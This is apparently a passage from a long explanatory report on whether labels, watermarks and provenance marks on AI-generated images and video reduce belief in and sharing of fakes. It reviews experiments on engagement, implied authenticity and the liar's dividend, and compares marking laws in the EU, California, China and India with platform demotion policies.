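The research has since grown to cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and eight experiments, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts received 7% to 8% fewer likes when people knew that AI had made them, and a combined measure of engagement that includes comments and shares was 7% lower. The TikTok data alone could not entirely rule out that creators who disclosed their use of AI had also changed what they posted, but the experiments support the idea that disclosure itself caused the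 drop.

Disclosing AI use probably lowers engagement by weakening the one-sided emotional bond that people form with creators they follow. Carney and colleagues conclude that this bond weakens partly because using AI looks like less effort. Science Says reports that people thought creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The drop in engagement disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require effort. It probably has little to do with truth, and the researchers found that worries about quality and wariness of artificial content didn't explain it either.

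That research covered creators' posts in general, not posts that fact-checkers had found misleading. Most people who see the bridge picture have no bond with the stranger who posted it, so there is no bond for a label to weaken. A label might have more effect on a channel like that of the AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", whose appeal depends on viewers trusting her as a person.

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found much larger effects, but in two online experiments with 325 and 371 people, not on a real platform. Participants looked at Instagram profiles with posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, gives these falls in emotional engagement, compared with human-created posts:

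| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Informative, such as an explanation of a product | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

People were also less willing to like or share posts labelled as AI-generated than posts labelled as human-created. But the human-created label could itself make a post more appealing. On real platforms, posts without an AI label usually have no label at all, so the difference would probably be smaller.

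The emotional posts in these experiments tried to create a sense of personal connection, so the results do not imply that labels work especially well on fakes, even though many fakes are emotional. A fake that makes people angry with the mayor, for example, does not depend on whether its maker seems sincere.

Not every study finds that engagement falls. *This Video Was Made by AI* (Lau) describes one in which disclosing the use of AI increased engagement with short videos, even though viewers thought less of their quality. Labels have not driven AI videos off TikTok either, although there might have been even more of them without labels. The video-editing company Kapwing estimates that more than half of the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts are low-effort AI videos (Tubefilter, 2026).

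### How much sharing an AI label might prevent

The TikTok results and the survey experiments may be compatible. Combining the two survey estimates for the AI label gives a change in willingness to share of about −0.06 SD (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.02). If willingness follows a bell curve, people share once they pass a threshold, and 20% would share the post without a label, then about 8% fewer people share it with the label. The interval runs from an 18% fall to a 3% rise.

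The surveys therefore could not have reliably detected a 7% fall like the one on TikTok, so their finding of "no significant effect" does not mean that labels have no effect. The TikTok result does not prove that labels have the same effect on fakes, because those posts were different and people engaged with them for different reasons.

The earlier examples of the formula for prevented sharing often used an assumed 20% cut in sharing from a label. That is slightly larger than the most optimistic figure in the range for an AI label's effect on one viewer's decision to share. On the same assumptions, the average results for labels warning that a post "could mislead people" imply a fall of about 17%.

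The effect on total sharing could again be larger than the effect on individual sharing. If each viewer leads to 0.5 further viewers on average, an 8% fall in individual sharing reduces total shares by about 15%. At 0.9 further viewers, the reduction is 47%. This is the strongest reason not to dismiss a small effect, but it applies only if labels do reduce individual sharing.

The evidence that labels affect belief is much firmer than the evidence that they affect sharing. Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe misleading AI images, and a clear warning greatly reduces a deepfake's influence but does not eliminate it. There is reasonable evidence that creators get somewhat less engagement when they disclose AI use, but no conclusive evidence that an "AI-generated" label makes people share fewer fakes.

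None of these studies compared how often people actually reposted the same misleading AI images with and without a label. A platform could make this comparison by hiding the label from a random group of users on posts that fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some people would miss a useful warning during the test, but the platform would learn whether the label reduces reposting enough to rely on it.

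## What labels do to true posts and to posts without a label

An AI label may also make people doubt a true story that has an AI illustration, or trust an unlabelled fake because the platform has labelled other pictures. The second effect matters because far more misleading posts go without a label than receive one.

### How a missing label can look like approval

Suppose a woman scrolling through her feed sees three pictures labelled "AI-generated", and then the fake bridge picture without a label. The implied authenticity effect would work like this:

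1. She notices that the platform labels AI pictures.
2. She assumes that it checks every picture.
3. She takes the missing label to mean that the bridge picture passed the check.
4. She believes the picture more than she would have on a platform with no labels.

Her mistake is the second step, since the platform may not look for the watermark in that picture, or someone may have removed it.

When a platform labels some AI fakes, it is reasonable to trust unlabelled pictures a little more. If 10% of the realistic pictures in a user's feed are AI fakes and the platform labels a third of those fakes, about 7% of the unlabelled pictures are AI fakes. But a user who assumes the platform catches nine in ten will estimate about 1%. A missing AI label is also no evidence that the caption on a real photograph is true.

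The idea comes from a 2020 study of fact-checking, in which Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found that people then rated the headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate. They called this the "implied truth effect". According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, the warnings lowered ratings of the headlines that carried them by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised ratings of the others by 0.011. In *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, First Draft asked whether labels on manipulated media might have a similar "implied un-manipulated effect".

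### The effect on unlabelled images

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs, and six showed images made or altered with AI, such as the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random. The labels read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Everyone rated whether the event in each image had really happened.

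| Type of image | Change in perceived authenticity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| AI image labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI image labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled images | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled real photographs only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images only | +0.011 (not statistically significant) |

The "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth as much.

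The increase in trust is clearest for real photographs, which deserved it. The evidence that labels also made people trust unlabelled AI images more is much weaker, and the experiment was too small to show whether the effect differed between the two kinds of image.

If the effects simply added up, the number of unlabelled fakes that would cancel the benefit of one label would be

**0.091 / 0.019 ≈ 4.8**

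The confidence interval for the spillover allows anything from about 3 to 15. Using the smaller estimate for unlabelled AI images gives about 8.

Platforms may not be far from that point. In the European sample of misleading posts from October 2025, 16.5% of those with AI material had a label, or about one labelled post for every five unlabelled. Counting misleading posts made without AI raises the unlabelled share further. Even if platforms labelled every post with AI material in that sample, there would still be about 3 unlabelled misleading posts for each labelled one on TikTok, 4 on YouTube, 13 on Facebook, 22 on X and 37 on Instagram.

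This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody knows whether the spillover stays the same size in a real feed. Participants saw three labels among twelve posts, and three labels might have no effect on how someone judges the hundredth post. The calculation also treats every fake as equally harmful and measures belief, not sharing. The participants were young, with an average age of 31, and good with the internet, so the results may not apply to older users.

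### True stories with AI pictures

An AI label describes the picture, but viewers may apply it to the whole story. If the bridge really had collapsed and a local news site with no photograph used an AI illustration, the label "AI-generated" would be accurate, but some readers might conclude that the bridge was still standing.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made people less likely to believe the posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some of the content had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. This supports the German result in a much larger sample.

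The drop in sharing contrasts with the results of Wittenberg and colleagues, who found no clear effect of an AI label on sharing. A larger experiment can detect a smaller effect, which may explain the difference. However, a label that discourages people from sharing true posts as well as false ones is a poor defence against fake content.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested true and false claims with both kinds of image. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union each judged 24 social media posts, six of each of these types:

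- false claims with AI images, such as a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham
- false claims with human-made images, such as an unknown species in Chernobyl
- true claims with AI images, such as Lady Gaga joining the second season of *Wednesday*
- true claims with human-made images, such as an attempt to save ballots from arson in Washington state

The first group saw no labels, the second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and the third saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts. The table compares the first group with the other two combined. The percentages are approximate, calculated from the published statistical model for a typical participant and post.

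| Type of post | Judged correctly without labels | Judged correctly with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 87% |
| False claim, human-made image | 72% | 69% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | 36% (no clear difference) |

Labels helped people reject about three more in every 100 false posts with AI images. But people accepted about three more in every 100 false posts with human-made images, and disbelieved about five more in every 100 true posts with AI images. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, although the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

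People seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. The results fit this simpler explanation better than the more hopeful possibility the researchers had considered, that labels would remind people to think harder about every post.

On these figures, one unlabelled false post with a human-made image would roughly cancel the benefit of one label, compared with about five unlabelled posts in the German experiment. The set-up may have exaggerated the effect, because participants were told to look for false claims, half the images were AI-made, and the groups with labels knew that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated. People scrolling for fun probably pay less attention to labels.

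People still relied on the labels when some were wrong. The group with some wrong labels caught fewer false posts with AI images than the group with correct labels. Wrongly labelling human-made images had no clear effect, but each participant saw only four of these. People were also bad at judging whether the labels were correct. In the group with correct labels, 67% thought they had seen unlabelled AI images, and 49% thought they had seen wrongly labelled human-made ones.

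In earlier discussions with 18 people, one group worried that AI labels on real historical photographs could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust. Even so, 76% of the survey participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### When a label makes a false claim more credible

One experiment found that an AI label made accurate posts less credible and false posts more credible. Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four were based on known rumours. Some had a red notice saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

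Lin and Zhang suggest that an AI label makes a false but factual-sounding claim more convincing because people associate machines with objectivity, and makes a good explanation less convincing because people consider AI cold and unaccountable. People with more negative attitudes to AI marked down accurate posts more heavily. On food safety, these attitudes also weakened the label's boost to false posts but did not remove it.

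A simpler explanation may be that the notice just made people less sure of their judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people already found credible and false ones that they mostly did not, so less certainty would move both ratings towards the middle of the scale. The experiment is also weak evidence about fake pictures, because it used only text and its data come from spring 2024.

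### Where the results conflict

*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) found no clear evidence of either side effect. In its experiments with political images, AI labels made people think humans had been less involved in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels did not change whether people thought the image was true or said they would engage with it.

In a follow-up, seeing labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. This was apparently because the missing label made these images seem more authentic, while the earlier labels made people more suspicious in general.

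| Study | Labels on true posts | Effect on unlabelled content |
|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Not tested | Images seemed slightly more authentic |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Belief and willingness to share fell | Content seemed more authentic |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Belief fell if the image was AI-made | People believed more false posts with human-made images |
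| Sanderson and colleagues | No effect of labels on perceived truth | Almost no overall effect on AI images |
| Lin and Zhang (text) | Credibility fell | Not tested |

The studies disagree less about unlabelled images than they appear to. Sanderson and colleagues studied unlabelled AI images, for which Pawelczyk and colleagues found no significant effect either. Sanderson's team also asked who had made the image, while the German experiment asked whether the event had happened. Someone could decide that a picture is AI-made and still believe that the event happened.

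The conflict over true posts is harder to resolve, but AI labels seem likely to make people somewhat less willing to believe true stories with AI pictures. The two experiments with 11,044 people are the strongest evidence because of their size, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same pattern with different posts. The results for text are more mixed, since Gallegos and colleagues found that labels did not change how accurate people thought an argument was.

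The effect on false posts with human-made images is the most worrying because these posts outnumber AI fakes, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI labels on headlines found no such spillover.

For now, few news organisations illustrate stories with realistic AI pictures, so labels probably do little harm to true news. The harm would grow if using such pictures became common, unless people also stopped treating them as suspicious.

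### Dismissing real footage as AI

People can also use the existence of AI fakes to deny real evidence. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit to those who do this the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and claims that someone cloned his voice. The claim may help him even if it ultimately does not persuade the court.

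*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely claimed the story was misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

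After written reports, these claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly more favourable. A false claim of misinformation also worked better than an apology or silence, though a plain denial may have worked as well.

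Politicians mostly did not gain support by claiming that a video was a deepfake. Only one of four tests found a significant increase, of 0.14 standard deviations, and in that test the politician blamed opponents. The claims did not reduce trust in the media either, although that trust was already low.

The best evidence for a liar's dividend concerns written stories rather than video. But the experiments took place in 2021 and 2022, when convincing AI video was rare. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in a repeat less than two years later, and the successful claim that a video was fake came from the repeat. Such a claim may well be more believable now.

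Claims that genuine videos are AI-generated have become common. In November 2026, the Greek technology site Techblog described several cases, including ones involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

*Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a less clear case. Four days after riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images and false narratives about the unrest, without saying which images he meant. He may have been right about some of them, and the report does not show that he was denying real footage. But nobody can check an accusation that doesn't identify any images, and it can also cast doubt on genuine recordings.

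### Whether watermarks help against false denials

Watermarks do little to stop people from dismissing real footage, because a genuine video normally has no AI watermark. They can occasionally make real footage easier to dismiss. They are good at exposing fakes, though. In October 2026, for example, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) used a SynthID watermark to identify a video on X as AI-generated.

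If more AI videos carried a readable watermark, the absence of one would be stronger evidence that a video is real. When 60% of AI videos carry a readable watermark, finding none lowers the probability that a video is AI-generated from 50% to only 29%. If 99% carried one, the probability would fall to about 1%, and a politician's false claim that a real video is AI-generated would be much harder to believe. The politician could still say that the forger had removed the watermark or used a tool that never added one, and both are possible.

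A watermark in a real picture can even help someone falsely deny the event it shows, whether the watermark was forged or added by accident. For example, a photographer could add one unintentionally by using AI to remove a distracting object from the background. A politician could then cite the detector's result to claim that the event was invented, although the result would correctly show only that the picture has a watermark.

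Marking real footage may be more useful. YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos whose Content Credentials confirm that a camera recorded them. Positive labels might also reduce the implied authenticity effect. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some true headlines, the extra trust in unlabelled headlines disappeared, presumably because people no longer took a missing warning as a sign of approval.

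Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warns that this approach could create false confidence in content marked as genuine. A signed video can still show a staged scene or have a caption that gives the wrong place. If viewers came to expect a camera record, they might also distrust a witness's real video that lacked one because the phone did not create it or a platform removed it.

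## What legal duties and ranking rules can change

AI companies promised in 2023 to develop watermarks, but no law required them to, and the promise put no duty on social platforms. The European Union, China, India and California now have laws on marking AI content, and some of these laws also apply to platforms. Platforms have also begun to show some AI posts to fewer people, which could reduce sharing even when a label would not change anyone's mind.

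### Requiring AI tools to mark their output

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and ensure that software can detect them as AI-made. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible".

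The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but providers of tools already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that this extra time has now run out. A company that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law should raise m, the share of AI-made fakes that carry a mark. In the earlier study of 50 image generators, the researchers found no machine-readable mark for 31. Any of those generators still offered in the EU now needs one.

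The marking duty does not cover every downloadable model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, apply the duty to open-source AI systems but exempt free, open-source components, including models that are not AI systems in themselves. Someone who downloads such a model may therefore make an unmarked fake picture at home without anyone breaking the marking rule.

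California addresses this gap through the websites that distribute models. Its AI Transparency Act applies to AI tools with more than a million monthly users, and an amendment called AB 853 adds duties for other businesses. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, websites that host generative AI systems may not distribute ones that break the marking rules. LexBlog says these websites include any site where Californians can download a model's weights. From 2027 this could put pressure on sites such as Hugging Face, though it won't affect copies people already have.

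An earlier version of the bill, scored in Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Legislative Scoring Report* (2025), would also have barred these websites from offering tools designed to remove marks. AGORA's summary of the enacted law mentions no such ban.

### Keeping marks intact and readable

The EU also has a voluntary code for companies that want a simple way to show they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds no legal duties, but it turns the law's general wording into specific steps. As IPTC describes them, companies that sign the section for providers agree to:

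- add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark
- keep existing metadata marks when someone edits a marked picture with their AI tool, as far as this is technically feasible
- forbid users, in their terms and conditions, from deliberately stripping metadata
- offer a free way to check for their marks

Keeping earlier marks should reduce contradictions, such as a picture that has an AI watermark but a signed record that does not mention AI. Terms and conditions are a much weaker protection, because a company usually cannot tell that someone took a screenshot.

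Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a shared standard that sends each file to the right detector, or put a readable tag in the file that names the detector to use. Either would save fact-checkers from trying one company's tool after another. IPTC observes that no existing technology meets all four of the law's requirements, so meeting this deadline depends partly on further research.

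An earlier draft of the code would have required a watermark that anyone could read. The law firm Freshfields reports that the final version made this one option among several. Platforms could read a public watermark more easily, but forgers could also more easily test their fakes against it. The Commission's guidelines still favour standard detectors that people can run on their own devices, which would have the same trade-off.

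By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the section on marking, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, but not xAI, ByteDance, Midjourney or Runway. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

The guidelines may also reduce misleading labels on real photographs. They exempt standard editing, such as removing dust spots or blurring a background, but not adding or removing people in a way that changes a picture's meaning. Under this test, the retouched photograph of the Galata Tower would probably not have needed an AI mark. Platforms can still set broader rules of their own.

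### Who has to tell the viewer

Under the AI Act, a deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. People must be able to see this disclosure when they first encounter the deepfake, without using special software or opening a menu. The rule would solve the problem of late labels if it applied to everyone who posts deepfakes.

The duty to label deepfakes does not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this exemption covers someone who makes deepfakes for personal reasons and shares them on social media. The person who posted the bridge picture would normally have no duty to label it, and the same is probably true of Ian Weber's picture of Maduro. But anyone who regularly earns money from such posts counts as a professional. The operator of a channel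 like "Dr. Isabela Navarro", which made money through YouTube, would therefore have to tell viewers that the doctor is AI-generated.

The AI Act does not require social platforms to label AI content when they only host other people's posts, but the guidelines "strongly" encourage them to preserve marks and help people detect such content. The marking rule also does not require anyone to show the result of a check automatically. The guidelines interpret "first exposure" to a machine-readable mark as the moment a person decides to check the file, so the rule mainly helps people who are already suspicious.

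A different EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks to society, including risks to elections and public debate. Article 35(1)(k) lists "prominent markings" on realistic fakes as one way to do this. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the article does not make labels compulsory, although official guidance on elections recommends that platforms use them and keep them when people reshare a post.

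This article is broader than the AI Act because it covers generated or manipulated media regardless of the tool used to make them. It could apply to the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, but it probably doesn't cover the old photograph of Saddam Hussein that people passed off as one of Maduro, since only the caption was false.

California will place a more direct duty on large platforms from 1 January 2027. The legislature revised the details in September 2026 in a bill called AB 2713, published by the news organisation CalMatters. Platforms will have to:

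- detect provenance data in the content they distribute
- show users when it identifies content as AI-made, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera
- let users inspect the data
- avoid knowingly stripping it, as far as this is technically feasible

The law would therefore forbid much of the stripping that audits have found. But platforms only have to recognise marks that comply or work with widely adopted standards. Content Credentials clearly meet that condition, but SynthID may not, because it is Google's own system. If it doesn't, a platform will have to recognise the original bridge picture from its metadata but can ignore the SynthID watermark in a screenshot.

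China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they require both visible labels and hidden metadata labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. Platforms must also check a file's metadata and warn viewers when it identifies the content as AI-made. The rules forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, or supplying tools for doing so, and leave the penalties to other laws.

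India's final rules, published in February 2026, require large platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is AI-made and to use technical measures to check the answer. Rijo notes that an October 2025 draft proposed labels covering at least 10% of a picture, but the final rules set no minimum size.

| Place | Must AI tools mark their output? | Must platforms show a label? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Not strictly, but the law lists labels as a way for the largest platforms to reduce risks |
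| California | Yes, if they have over a million monthly users | Yes, from 2027, when content carries standard provenance data |
| China | Yes, with visible and hidden labels | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes, for large platforms |

On paper, the Chinese and Indian rules most fully cover the steps between the AI tool and the viewer. But platforms there need a mark, an honest uploader or some other way to recognise AI content before they can label it, so a forger who removes the mark and lies about how the picture was made could still avoid a label.

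### Early evidence of compliance

Most of these duties are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on sharing. The limited evidence on compliance is mixed. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable marks in 15 of 17 files from ten popular AI tools. This result is encouraging, but it can't be compared directly with the earlier survey of 50 generators, which included many obscure ones. Indicator and WITNESS found that some companies appeared to have no public detector after the August deadline.

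Visible disclosures inside the picture or video remain uncommon. Rijsbosch and colleagues found them in 31 of the 141 social media posts in their sample that AI or other 3D software had generated. In 14 of these 31, the disclosure was only a small Gemini logo, and 25 of the posts already had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption. Many of the people who posted them may have had no legal duty to disclose anything.

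Professional campaigns don't always disclose AI use voluntarily either. In June 2023, before the new laws took effect, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign posted a video attacking Donald Trump that mixed real photographs with unlabeled AI-generated pictures of Trump hugging the infectious-disease expert Anthony Fauci. One video can't show how common this practice is.

### Reducing reach without persuading anyone

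Besides labeling a post, a platform that reads a mark can rank the post lower, stop recommending it to people who don't follow the account, or refuse to pay its creator. These last three measures don't depend on viewers noticing a label or caring about the truth.

The earlier formula for a post's total shares, p × N / (1 − R), shows why this could be powerful. Suppose the platform halves both the original audience (N) and the number of people who see each share, which also halves R. The total becomes

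**p × (N/2) / (1 − R/2)**

The table compares this with a label that makes each viewer 20% less likely to share.

| Further viewers per viewer at the start (R) | Fall in total shares with the label | Fall in total shares with half the reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 91% |

Halving reach works better in every row, and a 20% fall is already optimistic for a label that says only "AI-generated". Real reductions would be smaller, because people can also find a post through search, private messages or other platforms.

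However, lower ranking only affects posts that the platform recognises as AI-generated. AI material appeared in 24% of misleading posts on TikTok in October 2025, and about a third of the deepfakes in searches on risky topics had a label in August 2026. If platforms recognised a third of the AI fakes among misleading posts, hiding those fakes would remove about 8% of misleading posts on TikTok. On Instagram, where the AI share was 2.6%, it would remove less than 1%.

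Several platforms adopted measures of this kind in 2026. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists these:

| Platform | Measure |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Added a button for reporting low-quality AI posts in July, and software that recommends such posts less |
| Snapchat | Stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, from 2 August |
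| YouTube | Closed 16 channels in January under its policy on "inauthentic content", and clarified in July which videos cannot earn money |

The YouTube channels together had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion lifetime views, so closing them probably affected a lot of viewing. But Compare the Cloud does not report how much misleading content the channels had posted, or whether any of these measures reduced the sharing of fakes. Instagram's newer rules, by contrast, limit the reach of AI content only if its creator has not disclosed the use of AI.

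The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report moderation decisions to a public EU database, which gives some insight into how they treat the AI content they act against. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, 9.31% of the decisions Instagram reported between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned content tagged as synthetic media. Instagram removed or demoted 99.97% of that content, so it does more than add labels. But the data don't show whether a mark led to each decision, how many views the decision prevented or how much AI content Instagram left alone.

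When the researchers rechecked the 75 deepfakes in their sample two to four weeks later, only four had disappeared. The people who posted those four may have deleted them themselves.

### When disclosure costs more than hiding

Limiting the reach of all AI content would shrink the audience of many people who mislead nobody, such as someone who declares that an illustration is AI-made. It would not affect a forger who removed the watermark from the bridge picture. Snapchat's rule covers wholly AI-generated videos, so it could exclude an obvious cartoon but allow a real video with one AI-altered face.

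It could also make creators less honest. Suppose disclosing AI use costs a creator a share d of their audience. If they hide it, the platform catches them with probability c and then cuts their audience by a share s. A creator who cares only about audience size will hide the use of AI when

**d > c × s**

Suppose a platform does not demote disclosed AI posts, but people engage with them 7% less, which shrinks their audience by the same amount. If the platform catches a third of undisclosed AI posts and halves their reach, creators who hide their use of AI lose about 17% of their audience on average, so disclosure is the better choice. But if the platform halves the reach of every disclosed AI post, creators who disclose lose at least 50% of their audience. Those who hide lose only 33% on average, even if the platform removes every undisclosed post it catches.

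That is a good reason to penalise failure to disclose AI use instead of the use itself, as Instagram now does. But neither approach has much effect on a skilled forger, whose chance of being caught is close to zero.

A more precise rule would combine the watermark with other evidence. A platform could temporarily stop recommending the bridge picture because it has an AI watermark, is presented as an event from "This morning" in a real, named town, and is spreading quickly. A moderator could then check whether the bridge had fallen. This rule would leave most jokes and digital art alone, and moderators would review far fewer posts than if they checked every AI picture. It would sometimes delay a true story with an AI illustration, so the review would have to be quick.

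Refusing payment seems best suited to deterring people who make fakes for money. It could remove the main reason to run a channel with an invented doctor, but it would have made no difference to Weber, who posted his picture as an experiment.

### Arguments for and against mandates

The best argument for compulsory marking is that it leaves fewer easy ways to make an unmarked picture. Under a voluntary system, careful companies mark their output, and people who want unmarked pictures use other tools. A law also encourages companies to agree on formats, which would help with failures such as Pinterest reading OpenAI's records but missing Google's.

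Supporters also expect marks to help ordinary people. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* presents AB 853 partly as a response to scammers who use deepfakes. Someone who stops to check a suspicious video could benefit from marks, even if the marks do little about viral posts. California will also require new recording devices to embed provenance data by default from 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That could make it easier to rebut false claims that real footage is AI-generated.

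Opponents can argue that marking laws mostly bind people who were not trying to deceive anyone, because a forger can use an old model, strip the mark or post under the personal exemption. This is a strong reason to doubt that the laws will stop organised deception, but a weaker reason to oppose them, since many fakes come from people who don't take these steps.

Cost is a more practical concern. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a method is technically feasible does not depend on a company's resources, so a start-up cannot avoid marking just because it has fewer engineers than Google. But regulators can take cost into account, small companies face lower maximum fines, and providers can use another company's marking system. About half the organisations that had signed the EU code by the end of July were small, recently founded companies. This suggests that many of them consider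 the work manageable, though signing does not prove they have done it.

Visible labels also raise free speech concerns, especially for satire. In Kohls v. Bonta (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a separate California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it. The judge objected that the required notice could fill the whole screen and obscure the joke. The EU is more lenient with clearly satirical and artistic work, requiring only a disclosure that does not spoil it.

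Hidden marks interfere less with what people say, but they could threaten anonymity if they identified the creator. The EU guidelines say marking should not involve processing information about who made the content, and California does not require platforms to display personal information.

Labelling laws could also encourage platforms to put AI labels on real pictures, because a regulator can count the deepfakes a platform missed, while a photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled may have nobody to complain to. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that EU guidance for platforms does not specify how to handle the risk of mislabelling. A quick appeal for anyone whose picture gets an AI label would be a sensible addition, particularly where the label also reduces the picture's reach.
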